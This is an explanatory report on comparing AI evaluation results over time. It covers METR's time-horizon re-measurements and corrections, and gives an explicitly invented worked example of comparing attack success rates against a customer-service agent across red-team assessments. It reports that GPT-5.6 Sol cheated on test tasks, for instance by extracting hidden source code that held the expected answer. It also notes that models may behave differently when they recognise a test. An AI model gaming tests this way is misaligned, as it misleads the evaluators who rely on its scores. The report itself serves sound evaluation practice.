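Retesting requires the old system to be available and unchanged. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and the oldest ones, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the harness, the software that lets a model use tools. Some weren't important enough to the trend. Before developers retired o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, METR ran both models on the new tasks, but only in Vivaria, so their scores combine the new tasks with the old harness.

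If the old system is gone, an evaluator can sometimes run the new system on the old test instead, as with the March version of garak. This works only if someone has kept the old test working.

Re-measuring one system with the new method is rarely enough. If METR had re-measured only Sonnet 3.7, whose time horizon rose by 7%, it might have concluded that the new suite hardly mattered. The re-measured systems have to include some that are about as capable as those the evaluator wants to compare.

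The two tests also need enough tasks in common. Without them, an evaluator can still run one system on both tests but can't check whether a new harness changes the results on the same task. The shared tasks must also be hard enough to tell systems apart, since tasks that every system passes add very little. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the 1.1 suite as "now nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

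When so few tasks are informative, a handful can change the score substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on the full suite but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public. Almost all of that drop comes from removing RE-Bench, five research tasks on which the model did very well. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

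### The March 2026 correction

METR changed the horizons again on March 3, this time without changing any tasks or running any models. METR (2026) explained the change in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The curve-fitting program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

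The penalty had raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. As an invented example, take a strong model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. If the slope β is 0.7, its curve falls to 50% at 7.2 hours. If the penalty flattens the slope to 0.6, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 10.1 hours. Now take a weak model that succeeds on 20% of ten-minute tasks. Its curve reaches 50% at tasks shorter than ten minutes, so the same flattening lowers its horizon from 1.4 minutes to 1.0.

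Correcting the mistake therefore lowers the strong model's horizon and raises the weak one's, so the old horizons can't all be corrected by multiplying them by the same number. The size of the correction varies even among strong models. Metavert reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. It gives Opus 4.5 a corrected horizon of about 4.9 hours, 8% below the January figure of 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours).

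That puts Opus 4.5's 50% horizon almost exactly where it started, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, because the two changes of method happened to cancel out. Its 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes in the first report to about 49 in the corrected data, although the model had not changed. Someone who checked only the 50% figures might think METR's method had stayed the same.

METR could apply the correction to all the models because it had kept the results of their attempts. An evaluator can change the calculation using only stored results, just as it can use a new judge on stored replies. If the tasks change, the evaluator needs access to the model to run it again.

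The corrected curve still depends on debatable choices. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data were strictly better than its real performance. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow. Without them, it is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR's *Notes*, which have entries up to November 2026, list no further revision of the method after March. However, METR's page of current horizons still listed GPT-5 in September at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, the figure from the original suite.

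### GPT-5.6 Sol and runs that cheat

In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs:

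| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Runs discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A run in which Sol cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate what Sol can do, while counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding these runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time human work.

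METR concluded from other evidence that Sol is not far ahead of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication.

A bridging run with older models wouldn't have solved this problem. The three rules give nearly the same horizon for a model that rarely cheats, so an evaluator who tried them on such a model would conclude that the choice of rule hardly matters. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so rewording a task could change Sol's score a great deal and the older model's score very little.

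## How to report a comparison and its limits

The evaluator of the customer-service agent still has a March result of 12% and a September result of 7.4 out of 10. Suppose the evaluator also kept item-level records of every prompt, reply and verdict from both months. With those records, the evaluator can fairly compare at least part of the two assessments.

### The procedure

1. List every difference between the assessments. The list should cover the agent's model, system prompt and safeguards, the attacks, the attempts per prompt, the judge (with its version, instructions and cutoff), the threat categories, the scoring rule and the treatment of unscoreable attempts. If a report omits one of these, the entry is "unknown", not "unchanged".
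2. Rescore the stored replies from both assessments with one judge. People should label a sample from each version to check for the uneven judge errors described earlier. It is best to score both sets at about the same time, because a provider can change or withdraw a language model that serves as the judge.
3. Match the number of attempts. If one assessment made a single attempt per prompt, use only the first attempt from the other.
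4. Keep only the *shared subset*, the tests that both assessments ran in a matching form. Match the prompts by their text, since ID numbers and category names can mislead.
5. If the old system still exists, make a bridging run by testing it with the new method, as METR did with older models. If it doesn't, run the old tests on the new system.
6. State the strongest claim that the remaining data support.

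These steps leave the evaluator choices, and someone who tries three judges and several subsets can report whichever combination looks best. The evaluator should write down the judge, the matching rule and the statistical test before looking at any results, which researchers call *preregistration*. In July 2026, government institutes published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide, *Best Practice*, which defines preregistration and describes it as best practice.

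The outcome is one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What the evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable | The tests, attempts and scoring match | The two reported figures |
| Comparable after rescoring | The tests match, but the judge or scoring rule changed and the records survive | Two recalculated figures |
| Comparable on the shared subset only | Only some of the tests match | Figures for those tests, with no claim about the others |
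| Not comparable | No tests match, or nobody kept the records needed to match them | Nothing, though each result may still be useful by itself |

If a comparison needs both rescoring and a smaller set of tests, the narrower verdict applies. The verdict also depends on the question. Two assessments may be comparable for first attempts but not for persistent attackers, because one of them used each prompt only once. A verdict of "not comparable" doesn't mean that the system stayed the same.

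### The customer-service agent, resolved

The evaluator sent the agent 300 prompts in March and 400 in September. According to the notes to the September report, the score of 7.4 is ten times the share of prompts on which the agent resisted all ten attempts. So at least one attempt succeeded on 26% of the prompts, and a reader who compared this with the 12% from March would conclude that attacks had become more than twice as successful.

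Here is what happens to the two figures as the evaluator works through the steps. All the data are invented.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| As reported, as a share of prompts | 12% (36 of 300) | 26% (104 of 400) |
| Same judge for both | 14% (42 of 300) | 26% (104 of 400) |
| One attempt per prompt | 14% (42 of 300) | 11% (44 of 400) |
| Only the 120 shared prompts | 15% (18 of 120) | 7.5% (9 of 120) |

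Matching the number of attempts is enough to reverse the direction of the change. On the shared prompts, the ASR halved.

The company has since moved to a newer model, and the provider has withdrawn the old one, so a bridging run on the March agent is impossible. The evaluator could still run the prompts from the two dropped categories on the September agent, which would extend the comparison to all six March categories. Until someone does that, the verdict is "comparable on the shared subset only".

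### Two ways to test the difference

A fall from 18 successes to 9 could be partly luck. The simplest check treats the two months as independent samples. With success shares p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.075, and n = 120 prompts in each month, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] ≈ 0.0405,

or about four percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall of 7.5 points, so it runs from about −0.4 to 15.4. That includes zero, and an evaluator who stopped here would report no clear change.

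But the months aren't independent, because the evaluator used the same 120 prompts in both. The item-level records show what happened to each prompt:

| | Succeeded in September | Failed in September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in March | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Failed in March | 3 | 99 | 102 |
| Total | 9 | 111 | 120 |

The 105 prompts with the same result in both months give no information about the direction of any change. The other 15 do. If no prompt's chance of success had changed, each of the 15 would be equally likely to have succeeded only in March or only in September, like a coin toss. The *exact McNemar test* calculates how often 15 fair coin tosses would split 12 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction:

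p = 2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1) + C(15, 2) + C(15, 3)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × 576/32,768 ≈ 0.035.

A split this uneven would be fairly unusual if the agent hadn't changed. The matched data also give a narrower interval for the size of the fall. If b prompts succeeded only in March and c only in September, the interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which runs from 1.3 to 13.7 points.

The two methods give different results because some prompts are easier than others. If success in one month were independent of success in the other, we would expect only one or two prompts to work both times, but six did. An evaluator who draws many easy prompts will get a higher ASR in both months, and much of that luck cancels out in the difference. The unpaired formula doesn't account for this, so it overstates the uncertainty. It would be the right formula if the September prompts were a fresh sample.

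Researchers sometimes use an unpaired test on paired data. Wan and colleagues used the exact McNemar test to compare two attacks on the same requests. But they compared their two models with Fisher's exact test, which treats the samples as independent, even though both models had received the same 520 requests. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.10 on the agent's data.

However, a single mistake by the judge could move the p-value from 0.035 to above the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the 12 prompts that worked only in March had also worked in September, the split would be 11 to 3 and the p-value 0.057. The evidence is also weaker than it looks if several of the 12 are versions of the same trick. It is better to publish the four counts than to announce that the result is significant.

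An evaluator could also exaggerate the improvement by retesting only the 18 prompts that worked in March. Six of them worked again, so the ASR on those prompts fell by two thirds. Even an unchanged agent would probably have shown a fall, because a prompt that works half the time may have got onto the list by luck and will fail about half of its retests.

### These prompts, or prompts like them

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that a benchmark score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, a summary of this work by NIST, the US standards agency, two models may differ significantly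 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims about generalized accuracy are less certain because the evaluator could have drawn a different set of questions.

The same question applies to the agent's ASR. The interval of 1.3 to 13.7 points treats the 120 prompts as a sample of many similar attacks. If the company cares only about these 120, the interval is probably too wide, because the only uncertainty left is the randomness in the agent's replies. To measure that randomness, the evaluator needs to try each prompt several times, but in March each prompt was tried only once.

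Keller and colleagues recommend a method called a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates how difficult each question is as well as how well each system performs. In a simple version for the customer-service agent, p is the chance that an attack succeeds:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b × (0 for March, 1 for September) + uᵢ.

Here uᵢ is how easy prompt i is, a sets the general level for March, and b is the change between the two versions. This model could use all ten September attempts as well as the single March one. It needs more assumptions than the McNemar test, for example about how the uᵢ are distributed, and NIST advises evaluators to disclose assumptions like these. It also won't correct for a judge's bias unless it includes the judge's errors.

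### Which part of the agent changed

Neither calculation identifies the cause of the fall. The evaluator tested the whole agent twice, and the company switched models and rewrote the system prompt between the tests. A smaller p-value would be stronger evidence of a difference, but it would not help show which change caused it.

To separate them, the evaluator has to change one part at a time. Suppose the company runs its new model with the old system prompt on the 120 shared prompts. If about 18 attacks succeed, the new system prompt probably made most of the difference. If about nine succeed, the new model probably did. The company can't run the old model with the new system prompt, so it can't check whether that prompt alone would have worked equally well.

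The fall might also have little to do with security in general. The provider may have trained the new model on these prompts. If the attackers had refined their prompts against the March agent, those prompts would tend to work less well on almost any other agent. *Best Practice*, the Network's guidance, warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests they are being tested. A newer model that is better at recognizing tests could get a lower ASR without being any safer with real customers.

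### A limitations statement

The evaluator could report the comparison like this:

> Attacks succeeded on 18 of 120 prompts in March and on 9 of the same 120 in September, a fall of 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 13.7, matched by prompt; exact McNemar p = 0.035). Twelve prompts succeeded only in March and three only in September. The same language model, with the same instructions, scored all the replies. Its scores matched human labels on 92 of 100 March replies and 94 of 100 September replies, but samples of this size could miss a difference in its errors. The assessments are comparable only on these shared prompts, which cover four threat categories, and not on the two categories tested only in March or the four tested only in September. The comparison counts one attempt per prompt and doesn't show whether the agent has become safer against attackers who retry or adapt. In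 September, at least one of ten attempts succeeded on 26% of the full set of 400 prompts, but there is no equivalent figure for March. The company changed both the model and the system prompt between the assessments, and the data don't show which change lowered the attack success rate. The provider may also have seen the prompts in March and used them in training.

Here is a version that claims too much, with the problem in each sentence:

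| Overclaiming version | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| "The agent is twice as secure as it was in March." | The ASR halved for first attempts on 120 prompts. Security also depends on other attacks, on repeated attempts and on how much harm each success causes. |
| "Attacks now succeed only 7.5% of the time." | This leaves out the 26% for ten attempts on the full September set. |
| "We are 96.5% certain that the agent has improved." | The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed. It isn't the chance that nothing changed. |
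| "We fixed 12 of the 18 weaknesses." | Each of the 12 failed once in September. The records show that five of them worked on a later attempt. |
| "Our new system prompt made the difference." | The model changed too. |
| "The tests covered eight categories of threat." | This is true of the September assessment, but the comparison covers four. |

Some of these sentences contain only correct numbers, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't catch the problem. The statement about the 12 weaknesses is the easiest to make by accident, because it seems to just restate the table of matched results.

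### What the published guidance covers

Two of the papers discussed earlier end with recommendations for red teaming, while the official guidance is mostly about testing what models can do. NIST announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. Keller and colleagues' report is the companion to that guide, AI 800-3. The International Network's July document is its first best-practice guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

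| Guidance | On comparison | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Define what each ASR estimates, and compare only matching quantities. Check that the prompts test the behaviour in question. Report the judge's accuracy for each system and attack method. | The recommendations don't include keeping detailed logs |
| Wan and colleagues | State what counts as harm. Check the judge against human labels, and report its prompt, version and cutoff. Consider using several judges. | Numbers of attempts and differences between threat lists |
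| NIST, AI 800-2 (draft) | Design tests for comparability, document the settings, report uncertainty and qualify the claims. | Tests other than automated benchmarks |
| Keller and colleagues, AI 800-3 | Specify whether the claim is about fixed questions or similar ones too, and disclose the assumptions. | Attacks, since the three benchmarks contain ordinary questions |
| International Network | Use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every system compared. Label versions and keep full logs. | Red-team testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results |

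Chouldechova and colleagues' advice is the most useful for planning a test, because it starts with what the attack success rate is supposed to measure. It is less useful to someone who already has two mismatched reports. They warn about missing logs, but oddly, their four recommendations don't include keeping detailed ones.

Wan and colleagues distinguish *instruction compliance*, where the model did what the attacker asked, from *harmful consequence*, where the result could cause harm. Every definition of success should address this distinction. If the March judge counts any compliance and the September judge counts only plausible harm, the ASR will probably fall even if the replies are identical.

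The NIST draft is voluntary and focuses on capability, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft suggests reporting item-level results alongside the totals and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. The comment period ended on 31 March, and no final version appears to have followed. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST has since moved on to other subjects, with a November draft on uplift, the extra help that an AI system gives someone with a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

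The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. They argue that two agents can have the same success rate even though one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The developer can fix the first agent's weak spots, but nobody can predict which task the second will fail next. This is a good reason for security tests to make several attempts per prompt, even if the headline figure uses only one. If the evaluator had done this in March, the September comparison could have covered attackers who keep trying.

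The International Network's *Best Practice* has the clearest rule about comparison. Tests should always score outputs the same way, but they can generate them differently if the goal is to find out what each model can do at its best. This is because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

The guide excludes red teaming, even automated tests of refusals, but this distinction applies well to security. Reusing the March prompts shows whether the September agent resists those particular attacks better. To test whether it resists a skilled attacker better, the attacker has to write new prompts for it. These may differ from the March prompts, but the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts should match those in March. Most companies would probably care more about this second test, although reusing the prompts takes much less work.

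The Network also says that evaluators who adjust a test to get the best out of a model should do so on different items from those they use for the final result. The same rule applies to the developer. If the company's engineers wrote the new system prompt using the 120 shared prompts instead of a separate set, the fall from 18 to 9 would probably overstate the improvement.

### Disclosure and attackers

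A company may object that publishing all this would help attackers. That is a serious concern for the item-level records. Nine of the 120 prompts still worked on the first attempt in September, and anyone who had them could use them the same day. The 12 that worked only in March aren't safe to publish either, since they might work on another company's agent or on a second try.

But most of what a reader needs is safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that the evaluator made ten attempts per prompt or that the cutoff was 3 out of 5. The paired analysis needs just four numbers (6, 12, 3 and 99), and none of them reveals a prompt. A company can't plausibly cite the risk of attacks as a reason to withhold these details.

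The full records can go to a smaller group, such as an outside auditor who checks the matching and rescores a sample. Wan and colleagues plan to share their data more openly, releasing the replies, including harmful ones, for research use with a content warning. That seems reasonable for two old open models and a public set of requests, but less so for live attacks on a company's product.

When access is restricted, everybody else has to trust the people who have it. The company may also choose an auditor who is unlikely to embarrass it. It would help a little if the company published a hash of each prompt before the test, because an auditor could then confirm that it hadn't removed awkward prompts after seeing the results. Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI is working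 with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

### Tests that go stale

Comparing results over time requires some tests that stay the same, but developers learn to pass them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft on evaluation discusses this as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds AI tests, similarly argues that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the particular questions and not the general skill. garak's developers renew their probes for much the same reason.

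The evaluator can run two sets of tests in each assessment. The first set stays the same each time, including the judge and the number of attempts, so it shows how the agent has changed. The second is updated to include the latest attacks and shows how vulnerable the agent is now. The report should give the two results separately, because averaging them will make a harder batch of new attacks look like a decline in the agent's security.

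The core should be private if possible. NIST does this in a testing program it launched in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers submit models for testing on hidden datasets with common metrics and scoring, and NIST makes sure that nobody trains on the data. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not security. A private company will find this harder if its agent runs on another firm's model, because every test sends the core prompts to that firm. The company then needs a contract that forbids the firm from training on them.

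The core also has to be large enough to detect a real change. Suppose the agent's true rates in March and September were the ones the evaluator observed. If the evaluator repeated both assessments with 120 new prompts, the McNemar test would give a p-value below 0.05 only a little more than half the time. With a core of 120 prompts, the evaluator could easily miss a halving of the ASR, and would be even more likely to miss a smaller improvement.

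An evaluator can check whether the core prompts still measure resistance to a kind of attack by running them and a new batch, written to the same specification, on the current agent. If attacks succeed on 7.5% of the core prompts but 15% of the new ones, the agent has probably improved on the familiar prompts without getting much better at resisting that kind of attack. But the new batch might just be more effective by chance, so it should be about as large as the core, and someone who hasn't seen the results should write it.

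When some core prompts need replacing, it is safer to replace them gradually. If the evaluator replaces a quarter of the core each round, consecutive assessments still share the other three quarters and can be compared directly. Each link between rounds adds some error, so after several years a comparison through the chain will be much less reliable than a direct one. The evaluator can roughly check how much error has built up by keeping a few of the original prompts throughout.
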